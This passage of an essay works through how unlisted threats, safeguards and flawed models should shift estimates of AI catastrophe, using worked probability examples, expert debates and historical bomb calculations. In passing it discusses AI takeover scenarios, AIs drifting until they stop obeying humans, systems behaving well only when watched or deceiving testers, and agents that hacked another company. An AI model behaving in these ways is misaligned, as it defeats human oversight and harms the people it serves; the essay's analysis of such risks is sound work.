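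titotal complained in the comments that Soares had left out the claim that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and had in effect treated it as certain. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor by the standards of what is possible. The program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is a good reason to expect machines to out-think people, but like the comparison with chess it says little about a contest in which one side starts out in control of the power stations.

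We can tell which description fits by crossing out an item and asking whether the outcome could still happen. A catastrophe of this type can't happen if nobody builds the AI, or if the AI always loses, so those steps belong in a chain. "Some system rebels" is different, because bad training, theft or one careless company could each cause it, and it needs to happen only once. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of rebelling, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would rebel. Most of Soares's list is about this step and about whether people will hold off building dangerous systems, while titotal mainly doubts that the AI would win. A person could accept Soares's reasons for expecting a rebellion and still think it would fail.

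### Problems that solved themselves, or seemed to

Unlisted safeguards have turned up before. Nielsen recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s many people felt the same doom about population growth that some now feel about the climate or AI. Cities, birth control and better ways of producing and distributing food have mostly removed that fear, and some people now worry that there will be too few births. The ozone hole frightened him as a boy, but the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, largely dealt with it. He thinks very few people foresee how such problems will be solved, and that pessimism often involves some hubris, because it is easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

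That confusion reverses argument (a), and the lost passport calculation shows the error. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable safeguard exists, and a search with a 50% chance of finding it fails, their estimate should fall to 33%, not to zero. The detection chance may be higher for inventions than for routes to catastrophe, since people who discover a safeguard have few reasons to hide it. But people searching for a cure for overpopulation would not have come up with the growth of cities, because families moved there for their own reasons. The chance of detecting safeguards like that is close to zero, so a failed search is very weak evidence that none exist.

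Humanity's record of surviving past problems doesn't show that the risks were low, because only survivors can look back on such a record. If 100 civilisations each faced ten deadly problems, with a 20% chance of dying from each, about 11 would survive, and the historians of all 11 could truthfully write that their people had solved every deadly problem. They would write the same if the risk had been 1% each time, so they can't tell from their perfect record whether the risk was high or low.

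This applies only to dangers that would have left nobody to write about them. Overpopulation and the ozone hole were mostly not of that kind, as Nielsen says, and plenty of people would have survived to record a failure. A more ordinary weakness of his examples is that he picked them because they turned out well. He also discusses cases that look worse. He thinks the world has only narrowly escaped a large nuclear war so far. For decades he expected some surprise to make his worries about AI obsolete, but by 2023 he thought the problem was rapidly getting worse.

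### Colbourn's question

If it is fair to ask worried people for a convincing route to catastrophe, it is also fair to ask their critics how things will go well. Greg Colbourn did this on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Colbourn asked people who give a 1–10% chance of doom once AGI exists what they expect to happen in the other 90–99% of cases.

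Matthew Barnett gave the most detailed answer. He expects AI to improve without any more sudden jumps, so researchers will see dangers coming. He also expects governments to monitor computing power and companies to spend billions on safety to pass audits. He thinks training will usually produce systems that are friendly to people, because being good is simpler than lying. Eventually, he expects AIs to do every job, including management, and humans to retire on generous welfare payments.

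Barnett's story avoids a sudden massacre, to which he gives a single-digit probability, but it ends with AIs in effective control of the world. If people could never take that control back, this would be a catastrophe under the definition used here, and Barnett says his probability of doom is higher if doom includes human disempowerment. A month earlier, he had told a similar story, which he called "somewhat likely", in which the AIs' values slowly drift until the AIs stop listening to humans.

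David Johnston was at least 99% sure that people would make a commonsense effort to keep AI controllable. He put the chance that this effort would be enough, with no sudden change that defeats it, at 65%, and the chance that politics would then also turn out all right at 70%. Multiplied together, these give about 45%. That doesn't imply a 55% chance of disaster, because he notes that people might also face a harder problem, try harder and succeed, and that his standard for a good outcome may be stricter than Colbourn's. Listing only one path to a good outcome can leave out others, just as listing only one path to a bad outcome can.

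titotal offered eight ways for humanity to survive. AGI might disappoint, for example, or friendly systems might police the hostile ones, or small disasters might lead governments to ban the technology. titotal was virtually certain that at least one of the eight was likely, "or another one I haven't thought of yet". This is argument (b) in so many words, though with eight named safeguards in front of it.

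If each of the eight safeguards had a 25% chance of working and they were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would work. But several of them depend on titotal's judgement that people drastically overstate what AGI will be able to do, and if that is wrong, those safeguards will fail together. Colbourn hoped that any small disasters would lead to a ban, but he objected to the other seven. His first objection was that a disappointing AGI avoids his question, which was about what happens once AGI exists. Another commenter, Prometheus, asked what would stop somebody from building a stronger one afterwards, since "the game doesn't end after one turn." So an unlisted safeguard also has to keep working against every later system.

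Sanjay declined to fill in the blank. He said that the future had become so uncertain that he couldn't be confident of any outcome, and that even someone who puts doom below 10% may be unable to describe the other outcomes. His position is consistent and resembles Cowen's, but he adds that someone with these beliefs who puts the chance of doom at 1% should still be highly concerned. He can fairly leave the happy futures undescribed if he lets other people do the same with some of the disastrous ones.

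### A market in good outcomes

For the Manifold question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, Yudkowsky listed 15 reasons why things might go well. Traders on the site bet play money on which reason will turn out to be the right one. These were the leading prices on 25 March 2026.

| Reason for the good outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding it for being kind | 17% |
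| Making AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading developers manage it in time | 15% |
| AI systems successfully do the safety research | 13% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes the current kind | 9% |
| Something wonderful that no listed option describes well | 8% |
| Progress is slow enough for safety work to keep up | 8% |
| The world agrees to hold off building powerful AGI until people have found another way forward | 7% |

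The 8% on "something wonderful" is the closest thing to a published estimate of the share of good outcomes that would come from unlisted safeguards. Suppose a pessimist reached a 10% chance of a good outcome by adding up the probabilities of every reason on the market's list. If those reasons cover only 92% of the good outcomes, the total becomes 10% divided by 0.92, or 10.9%, and his estimate of catastrophe falls from 90% to about 89%. If he had thought of only the top three reasons, which cover 45%, the change would be larger, and his 10% would become 22%.

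There are several reasons not to rely on these prices. They are all conditional on things going well, so a trader who thinks survival almost certain and one who thinks it almost impossible could agree on every price. Nobody will be around to settle the bets if there is a disaster. Even without one, the payout may be decades away and is in play money, so traders have little reason to correct a bad price and may just bet on the option they like. Someone would also have to decide why things went well, and historians can disagree about that kind of question for a century.

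"Okay" also has an unusual meaning here. Existing humans must escape death and other awful fates, and the future must contain at least a fifth of the value of the best possible one. Humanity could keep control of its future without meeting this standard.

Yudkowsky warns traders not to be impressed by his own list, because splitting good outcomes into many stories makes them seem more likely, as support theory predicts. One option, which was trading at 3%, is a joke in which a long list of good outcomes impresses reality so much that they become more likely.

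### Have people looked as hard for safeguards?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that people have put more effort into finding arguments for the danger of AI than against it. If he is right, this is a reason, missing from argument (b) so far, to expect more safeguards than threats among the things nobody has thought of.

Suppose ten important considerations point to danger and ten point to safety, and people have found eight of the first kind but only four of the second. Two that point to danger and six that point to safety are still undiscovered, so the next discovery has a three in four chance of being reassuring.

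More effort could have gone into finding dangers than safeguards, because someone who fears AI may make a career of studying the danger, while someone who finds the idea silly usually does something else. Colbourn, who is himself worried, said that there were plenty of stories about doom and asked where the stories about success were. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to look for evidence that their products are safe, and they can pay people to find it.

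Unequal effort alone doesn't show that the undiscovered considerations favour safety. Suppose there were ten considerations for danger and only four for safety, and people had found eight of the first and all four of the second. The published arguments would look the same as before, but everything still undiscovered would point to danger. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what happens when people search from the sceptical side. RAND's team did that and found a reason to worry less about nuclear war and a reason to worry more about industrial greenhouse gases. One mixed result doesn't settle much, but if several more such searches kept finding new safeguards, Sempere's point would justify a real reduction in estimates of the danger.

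Selection also doesn't change how good the existing arguments are. Carlsmith's third premise, for example, is no weaker because its author was worried. The imbalance should instead change how much readers infer from the number of arguments they have heard. Someone who has read ten essays about how AI could go wrong and one about how it could go right would do better to read more of the second kind than to guess how much to discount the first.

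## Work out which way the unknowns move the estimate, and how far

Clara can now raise her estimate to account for threats she hasn't listed and lower it to account for safeguards she hasn't listed. In making both corrections, she assumes that the rest of her thinking about AI is sound. But she may also have misunderstood how AI systems learn or relied on a flawed argument, and adding more threats or safeguards to her list wouldn't fix those errors.

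Unknown unknowns should sometimes lower an estimate of the danger and sometimes raise it. People often cite them as an objection to a high estimate, arguing that it should come down because nobody can be so sure about the future.

### The correction for a flawed account

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument could be flawed, so a reader also has to ask how likely it is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it is.

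Working this out takes three figures. The within-model estimate, m, is the probability you get if your account of the situation is correct. The chance that your account is wrong is w. The fallback estimate, q, is the probability you would give if you learned that your account was wrong, but not how.

Suppose Clara's m is 10%, her w is 30% and her q is 2%. Of 1,000 people in her position, 700 have a correct account, and 70 of those face a catastrophe. The other 300 have a wrong account, and 6 of those face one. That makes 76 out of 1,000, or 7.6%. In general:

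estimate = (1 − w)m + wq

Subtracting m from both sides gives the size of the correction:

change = w(q − m)

So the estimate falls if q is below m and rises if q is above m. If they are equal, it doesn't change, however large w is.

In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The corrected estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report's argument.

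The correction is proportionally largest for the most confident estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano discussed whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Nobody can be that sure that they made no mistake, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the wq term.

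In general, extra doubt can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any q will raise it. Likewise, nearly any q will lower an extremely high figure. Most published estimates of AI risk are between these extremes, so the correction can go either way.

They also admit that their argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it fails and the one in a billion can be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it holds still raises the figure to about one in ten million.

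### How often careful people get it wrong

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues collected evidence on each. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a slip can kill. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Auditors of spreadsheets in everyday use found an error rate of about 88%. A widely used Java search routine had a bug that nobody noticed for nine years, because it appeared only when someone searched a very large list.

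Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. But a statistical model suggests that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are also not retracted.

Theories fail less often, but when they do the error can be enormous. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. The error was in his theory rather than his arithmetic, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which keeps the Earth's interior hot.

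These error rates don't give w directly, because w should be the chance that an account is wrong enough to make m useless, which is smaller than the chance that it contains an error. Most of the mistakes in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* came from rounding and copying, and few of those would overturn a paper's conclusion. Even when an argument has a serious flaw, its conclusion may still be right. The safety case for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that the Moon and stars have survived similar collisions. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves in a part of the universe that had survived. When they corrected for this, the limit on the risk was lower, at one in a trillion.

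For AI, w must still be far larger than one in a thousand, because an estimate of the danger consists mostly of judgements about machines that nobody has built. Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, suggests judging an account from the outside, by how long you have thought about the subject and how many of your predictions have come true. Someone who began reading about AI last month and has predicted nothing might set w at 70%, while someone whose forecasts have held up for ten years might set it at 20%, though both figures are only judgements.

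A second argument can reduce w if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. The physicists who assessed the black holes argued that such black holes would decay at once, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, which would make them easy to stop, and that any that did neither would already have destroyed stars we can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the black holes to be dangerous. Arguments about AI more often share a weakness, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. Someone's five reasons to expect a catastrophe may all depend on AI systems pursuing long-term goals of their own.

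### Two bomb calculations

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei in the air. Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb would not create the necessary heat and pressure. But as Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, nobody had yet measured how readily the nuclei would react, so the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

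In 1946 Edward Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos wrote up the calculation in detail. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Where they lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous value, and they still found that losses exceeded gains. They wrote in their summary that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

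They ended by saying that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, so further work was highly desirable. Long afterwards, Bethe told the journalist John Horgan that his colleagues had shown "in great detail why it is impossible" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). In the formula, "impossible" means that m is zero, which leaves an estimate of wq. If a reader in 1946 had given the calculation a 1% chance of being badly wrong (w), and ignition a one in a thousand chance in that case (q), his estimate would have been one in 100,000, which is high enough to justify checking again when the danger is to everyone alive.

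In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California checked again, working out what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. A separate calculation that finds such a wide margin greatly reduces w.

The other calculation underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, under the name Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives its scientists' prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

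The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, as if it would take no part in the explosion. Ord and colleagues repeat this explanation as an example of a model that was too narrow, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say it is false. Nobody disputes the size of the designers' error, but its cause is less certain than most accounts suggest, and Ord and colleagues may have repeated a mistake in a paper about hidden mistakes.

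Five weeks after Bravo, a rival laboratory tested a bomb called Koon in the same series. Its designers expected about 1 megaton and got 0.11. Both teams had good reason to doubt their calculations, but they could not have known from that doubt alone whether the explosion would be bigger or smaller than expected.

### Working the cases

The table applies the formula to three people. One is nearly certain of catastrophe, one is nearly certain of safety, and one is Clara, whose fallback estimate takes three different values.

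| Within-model estimate (m) | Chance the account is wrong (w) | Fallback estimate (q) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 19% |

The pessimist and the optimist each have a 20% chance of being wrong. Allowing for that chance lowers the pessimist's estimate by ten percentage points and multiplies the optimist's by eleven. Anyone who objects to the pessimist's estimate because the future is hard to predict should be ready to make the same objection to the optimist's.

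Clara's doubt lowers her estimate only if q is below 10%. With w at 30%, her estimate could fall only to 7% if q were zero, but could rise to 37% if q were 100%. To lower her estimate from 10% to 1% this way, a critic would have to persuade her both that her account is at least 90% likely to be wrong and that the danger would be close to zero if it were. Her account would then hardly matter, because she would have adopted the critic's fallback estimate.

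Arguments about whether Clara is too confident are mostly about w, which determines how far her estimate moves. To tell whether it should move up or down, people also have to discuss q.

### Where the fallback estimate comes from

Ord and colleagues say that q is the hardest figure to estimate, and that few people would claim to have much idea of it. One way to estimate it is to imagine that an honest expert who has seen how things turn out tells you only that you have made a serious mistake about AI. Your q is the estimate of the danger you would then give.

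Which way the unknowns move a person's estimate depends on where that person started. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel observes that when a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can only move people so far, so their starting point matters a lot. Some people who are very worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone. Garfinkel thinks they start near 50% and want evidence before lowering their estimate, while he starts from a low figure and wants evidence before raising his. If both lost confidence in their arguments, their estimates would drift in opposite directions.

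Garfinkel also suggests that for many possible threats, there is about a 90% chance that people would worry less if they understood the threat much more clearly. This is not a reason to worry less now. Suppose someone puts the danger at 10% and expects that in nine cases out of ten a better understanding would lower his estimate to 1%. In the remaining case it would have to rise to 91% for his expectations to average 10%, so 10% is already the right figure for what he knows today. As Garfinkel says, it is coherent to think that you would probably find the risk small if you could see it clearly, and still to treat it as serious because you can't.

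A single q may also be too crude, because an account can fail in several ways. One reader of Ngo's post recommended naming the circumstances in which your own account would fail. Clara might divide her 30% into three equal parts. If AI progress stalls, she would put the danger at 1%. If people can't shape an AI system's goals through training in the way she had assumed, she would put it at 50%. The third part covers mistakes she can't describe, and for those she sees no reason to depart from 10%. Her corrected estimate is then 7% + 0.1% + 5% + 1%, or about 13%. She could defend each of those figures with reasons about AI, which would be hard to do for a single q that covered all three.

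### Alice and Bob

Langosco uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to illustrate an argument he kept hearing. Alice thinks people are on track to build an AI smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it or how to persuade one another not to build it. Every plausible scenario she has come across ends with the AI taking over, so she gives catastrophe a high probability. Bob replies that her estimate should be much lower because people are bad at predicting the future, especially the future of new technology. Langosco says he has seen this exchange with Alice at 10% and Bob at 0.5%, and also with Alice at 90% and Bob at 10%.

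Langosco thinks that optimists and pessimists about AI are equally uncertain, and that they disagree about whether success or failure is the default. In a default-success situation, accidents are rare. Flying is an example, because an airliner usually crashes only when several things go wrong at once, such as bad weather, a missed message and a pilot misusing the checklist. In a default-failure situation, accidents are normal. A new program usually crashes the first time it runs, and after the programmer fixes that bug, a second one crashes it again. Langosco says failure is the default when people do something for the first time, or when a competent opponent is trying to break what they have made. He thinks AGI meets both conditions.

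If AI is a default-failure situation, Bob's point is evidence against his conclusion. Langosco imagines running a company's software security and believing the system is almost certainly insecure. Hearing that he doesn't completely understand the system and could be mistaken would not reassure him, because someone who doesn't understand a system is unlikely to have made it secure.

The comparison holds for some kinds of ignorance but not others. The engineer should worry more if he is unsure how the system works, but if he is unsure whether anybody wants to break into it, he should worry less than if he knew thieves were trying. Langosco gives an example of each for AI. He doesn't know what abilities the first AI to surpass human scientists will have, and this makes him more pessimistic, because a safety plan that depends on guessing those abilities will probably fail. He also doesn't know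 whether governments will restrict the training of large systems. He thinks they are unlikely to delay AI by more than ten years, but being unsure makes him more hopeful than he would be if he were certain they would do nothing.

Langosco accepts that doubt should lower a very high estimate, and he illustrates the reasoning with numbers he doesn't claim as his own. In his example, almost every detailed future that someone imagines ends in extinction, so m is 99%. That person thinks the account behind the figure is almost certainly wrong, but that most surprises would make things worse. A few surprises would help, such as better methods for seeing what an AI is doing, stricter regulation, or a scientific community that takes the danger more seriously. Each is unlikely to be enough, but together they might have a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, which would lower the estimate to 90%.

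In the formula, the 99% has almost no effect on the answer. If the account is 95% likely to be wrong, q must be about 90% for the answer to be 90%. If the account were only 20% likely to be wrong, a q of 54% would give the same answer. So the sketch depends on the claim that most surprises are bad. Langosco doesn't defend that claim in detail, but refers readers to Soares for the reasons to think AI is a default-failure situation.

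He also argues that 90% is not much harder to justify than 10%, because the risk of extinction from a new technology starts close to zero. This is true only if the starting risk is extremely low. If it is 0.1%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 111 to reach 10% and then by another 81 to reach 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes nearly as much evidence as getting to 10%. If it is one in a million, reaching 10% takes a factor of 111,111, and going from there to 90% still takes only 81.

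titotal, who is on the default-success side, replied that Langosco had left out what people like titotal are uncertain about. To call AI a default-failure situation is already to claim that all four steps in titotal's chain will happen. A person who is really uncertain should doubt each of them, and therefore doubt the label.

This reply makes q a weighted average. Suppose Clara would put the danger at 90% if AI were a default-failure situation and at 2% if it weren't. If she thinks the two equally likely, her q is 46%, and her corrected estimate rises from 10% to about 21%. If she gives default-failure only one chance in ten, her q is about 11% and her estimate hardly changes. Below about one chance in eleven, her doubts lower the estimate. Langosco answered that he hadn't tried to show which label is right, and both of them agreed that discussing the evidence is better than vaguely invoking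 uncertainty.

### Which kind of situation is AI?

It would help to know how often people can recover from a failure and try again. New programs fail all the time, but software still works because programmers can fix a crash and rerun the program. A high failure rate is catastrophic only when people can't recover from the first bad failure. If there is a 90% chance that the first superintelligent system will go badly wrong, and a 5% chance that people could not recover if it does, the danger is 4.5%. If the chance that they could not recover is 80%, the danger is 72%. Evidence that AI systems often misbehave helps to estimate the chance of failure, but not the chance that people could not recover.

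The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company evidently did not behave as their developers wanted, which is evidence for default-failure. People were still in charge afterwards, which is reassuring about systems of that ability but not about much more capable ones.

Investigators can also count how many safeguards failed in each incident. AI is starting to look like a mature industry if incidents usually take three or four failures together, as with airliners, but not if a single wrong setting is regularly enough to cause one. A separate question is whether the system acts as an opponent. A system that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching might in effect be looking for the weak point in its own design, which a bridge can't do. Evidence of such behaviour would move AI closer to Langosco's security example.

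One commenter on Langosco's post argued for default-success on the grounds that nearly all technologies developed for profit turn out somewhere between tolerable and very good, and that companies have a massive incentive to make AI useful and therefore safe. The first argument depends on which technologies AI is compared with, which is the old dispute about reference classes. The incentive is a better argument, though it works best against harms that customers notice quickly. The commenter concedes that leaded petrol, which companies sold profitably for decades, was an exception.

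The answer may also differ from one part of the problem to another. Geoffrey Miller commented that, by default, he expects formal global regulation of AI to fail but a moral backlash against AI to succeed. Langosco agreed that it is better to judge the routes to safety separately.

Small incidents can also test a person's account. Ord and colleagues point out that if an estimate of a great disaster also implies how often lesser ones should happen, that rate can be compared with the record. Suppose Clara's account implies one serious loss of control over an AI system every ten years, and three happen in one year. If her account were right, the chance of three or more in a year would be about one in 6,500. She should raise w sharply, and because the surprise was a bad one, she should probably raise q too. If her account had instead predicted frequent trouble, ten quiet years in which AI became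 far more capable would be a reason to lower her estimate.

### Correcting for the same doubt twice

Clara first put the danger from the routes on her list at 7%. She raised her estimate to 10% because she thought that 30% of the danger lay in routes she hadn't listed. She could have made the same correction with the formula by keeping m at 7%, assuming a 30% chance that her list is missing something important, and putting the danger at 17% in that case. The formula then gives 10%, because 70% of 7% is 4.9% and 30% of 17% is 5.1%.

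It is a mistake to make both adjustments, because that counts the same omissions twice. If she raises 7% to 10% to allow for missing routes, and then applies the formula with the same w and q for the same reason, she gets 12.1%, which is 2.1 points too high.

Double counting can just as easily make an estimate too low. Someone who has already allowed for an unlisted obstacle at each step towards catastrophe counts the same possibility twice if they then cut their estimate again because "something nobody has thought of might save us".

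To avoid this, Clara can write down what her w covers. Once the missing routes are in m, w should cover only other mistakes, such as a wrong belief about how training works. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a mistake, and keeps q at 17%, her corrected estimate is 10.7%.

The same care applies to other people's published figures. A person who says 90% may have started at 99% and already come down to allow for unknowns, and Langosco thinks most people who give very high estimates have done this. A sceptic who says 1% may likewise have started at 0.1%. Correcting either figure again would be a mistake, but you usually can't tell from the number alone whether it has already been corrected.

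### Reporting both figures

Ngo thinks this ambiguity ruins a lot of conversations about AI. He distinguishes two norms for stating a probability. Under "inside view norms", people report the probability their own account implies, which is m here. Under "Knightian norms" (named after Knightian uncertainty, which is hard to quantify), they first adjust m for flaws and gaps in their account that they can't identify, then report the corrected estimate.

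Ngo prefers the adjusted figure for subjects like the distant future, where people may not be asking the right question. He imagines asking someone two centuries ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could have considered every science he knew or could imagine, and would very likely still have missed computer science.

People misunderstand each other when the speaker follows one custom and the listener assumes the other. Suppose one person says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%, and the other asks how anybody could be so confident about something unprecedented. The first replies that he has thought about it a great deal and sees hardly any way to survive. The second says nobody can forecast that well, and both get frustrated without having discussed AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

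He advises describing your account before you describe the world. A listener can respond to "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" by suggesting another path, whatever they think about forecasting. If you do give a number, he suggests saying how you reached it, for example that it is 90% on your inside view, without the adjustment most people would make.

He also says that an honest report might give a claim an X% chance of being true and a Y% chance of being false, with Z% left over for the possibility that the whole account is wrong. He warns that people often add Z to "false" instead, because they feel that whoever makes the claim has the burden of proof. This amounts to setting q to zero in the formula without saying so. Someone who does this for both "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "people will keep control of AI" will end up with probabilities that don't add up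 to 100%.

Some of Ngo's readers doubted that wording claims more carefully would settle much. One thought that Cowen would still object if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%" instead of "more than 90%", because they disagree about how to reason about AI. Another pointed out that doubting your account gives you no reason to expect a good outcome unless the view you fall back on is reassuring. Ngo accepted that there are deep disagreements, but wasn't sure how much they would matter once people discussed the details.

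Clara could follow his advice by saying, "If I'm right about how AI works, I'd put the danger at 10%. I think there's a 30% chance I'm wrong, and in that case I'd put it at 2%, so my overall estimate is about 7.6%." A listener who thinks 2% is far too low can replace it with 40%, which raises the overall estimate to 19%, and ask her why she thinks the danger would be lower if she's wrong.

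## Check whether the reasoning could dismiss any evidence at all

A listener could also tell Clara that there may be something she hasn't thought of, without discussing any of her figures. That is true of her 7.6%, but it would be just as true if she had said 1% or 60%, or if every AI company announced tomorrow that its systems were trying to escape. Critics of the appeal to unknown unknowns object that if the mere possibility of an unlisted factor is enough to set aside evidence that AI is dangerous, it is enough to set aside evidence for anything, because nobody can be certain that a list is complete.

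### A drug trial and a bridge

Doctors give a new heart drug to 300 patients and a placebo to 300 others. A year later, 15 patients on the drug have died, compared with 30 on the placebo. A sceptic says that something nobody has thought of may have caused the difference. He could be right, so the researcher in charge should allow for that possibility, but she has to decide how much weight to give it.

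Suppose she thought before the trial that the drug had a 20% chance of working. If it works, the chance of a result at least this good was 50%. If it doesn't, luck alone would produce one about 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 50, and her confidence in the drug rises to 93%. She then adds a 4% chance that a flaw nobody has noticed would make a useless drug look this good. A useless drug would now produce such a result about 5% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 10 and her confidence rises only to 71%.

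The unlisted flaw weakens the trial as evidence, but to dismiss the trial entirely, the sceptic would have to believe that a useless drug would look this good half the time. If he believes that, he should explain why, and he should also reject other medicines that doctors approved because of similar trials.

Suppose an inspector finds a deep crack in the main girder of a bridge. The owner keeps the bridge open, saying that something nobody has thought of may be holding it up. He could have said the same if she had found ten cracks. A neighbour who wants the bridge closed could dismiss a clean report in the same way, by saying that there may be a fault no inspector knows how to look for.

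The owner's remark has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he could make it just as easily whether the bridge was sound or about to fall. If he had said instead that engineers had found cracks like this in 200 bridges of the same design and that 190 were still standing 20 years later, he would have given the inspector a rate to use in her calculation, even if nobody knew why those bridges had stayed up.

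A defender of the appeal can fairly reply that AI is not like either case. Doctors assign the drug at random, so even undiscovered causes of heart disease should be spread roughly equally across both groups. Engineers can park loaded lorries on a bridge, and if it holds, it is strong enough even if nobody knows why. Both methods deal with unknown factors without listing them, and nobody can run a similar test on the arrival of superintelligence. This is a good reason to trust an estimate of AI risk less than a drug trial. But trusting the estimate less is a reason to lower it only if the estimate we would otherwise fall back on is lower, and the defender still has to argue that it is.

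### Conservation of expected evidence

Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof that a woman was guilty, and a good life as proof too, because they said witches try to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Anyone who heard about a single case would hear only half of this reasoning and might find it sensible.

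Yudkowsky uses Spee's account in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* to explain a law of probability. Before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the estimates you might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely you think each one is, must equal the estimate you hold now:

estimate now = (chance of the finding × estimate after it) + (chance of no finding × estimate without it)

If a finding would lower your estimate, failing to get it must raise your estimate. Suppose Clara puts the danger at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that within two years researchers will invent a reliable way to check what an AI system is aiming at. She will lower her estimate to 2% if they do, so she has to raise it to 12% if they don't.

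| What Clara is waiting for | Chance that it happens | Her estimate if it does | Her estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable way to check an AI system's aims | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Testers catch an AI system deceiving them | 30% | 17% | 7% |

Each row averages to 10%. In the first row, a one in five chance of an eight-point fall balances a four in five chance of a two-point rise. An unlikely finding can therefore change her estimate much more than the likelier one can.

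People on both sides break this rule. Some worried people treat it as a sign of danger when an AI system deceives its testers, and also when it behaves well, because they think it is hiding something. If Clara suspects concealment, she has good reason to lower her estimate only slightly when a system behaves well. But good behaviour can raise her estimate only if bad behaviour would lower it, which could make sense, since a system that testers catch lying is at least not a perfect liar. Some optimists take a quiet year as a sign that there is no problem and a year full of incidents as a sign that people catch problems in time, but the two can't both be reasons to lower their estimates.

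### "Something will turn up" and "it would find a way"

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists dozens of positions from which someone might conclude that superintelligence is no cause for worry. One is that seemingly impossible technical problems often get solved, so "human ingenuity will figure something out." Another is that there are "no unknown unknowns that could lead to unprecedented capabilities". The list presents these separately, and someone could hold either alone. A person who holds both needs to explain why undiscovered ideas would help people but not the AI.

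The claim that "human ingenuity will figure something out" can't be proved wrong if it has no deadline, because whenever a safety method fails, a defender of the claim can say that the next one will work. The defender could make the claim testable by predicting that, by the end of 2028, testers will be able to pick out from ten AI systems the one whose developers secretly trained it to pursue a harmful goal. If the testers failed, the defender would have to become less confident in the claim.

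The argument that "a superintelligence would find a way" has the same weakness. If someone shows that a virus wouldn't kill everybody, a defender of the argument can say that the AI would use another method, and can repeat this reply whenever someone rules a method out. The defender could instead predict that each new generation of AI systems will get around its restrictions in tests more often than the last, even after developers have closed every gap they know of. Suppose this prediction has a 70% chance of coming true if a catastrophe is coming, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should then raise that estimate to 21% if the prediction comes true and lower it to 4.5% if it fails.

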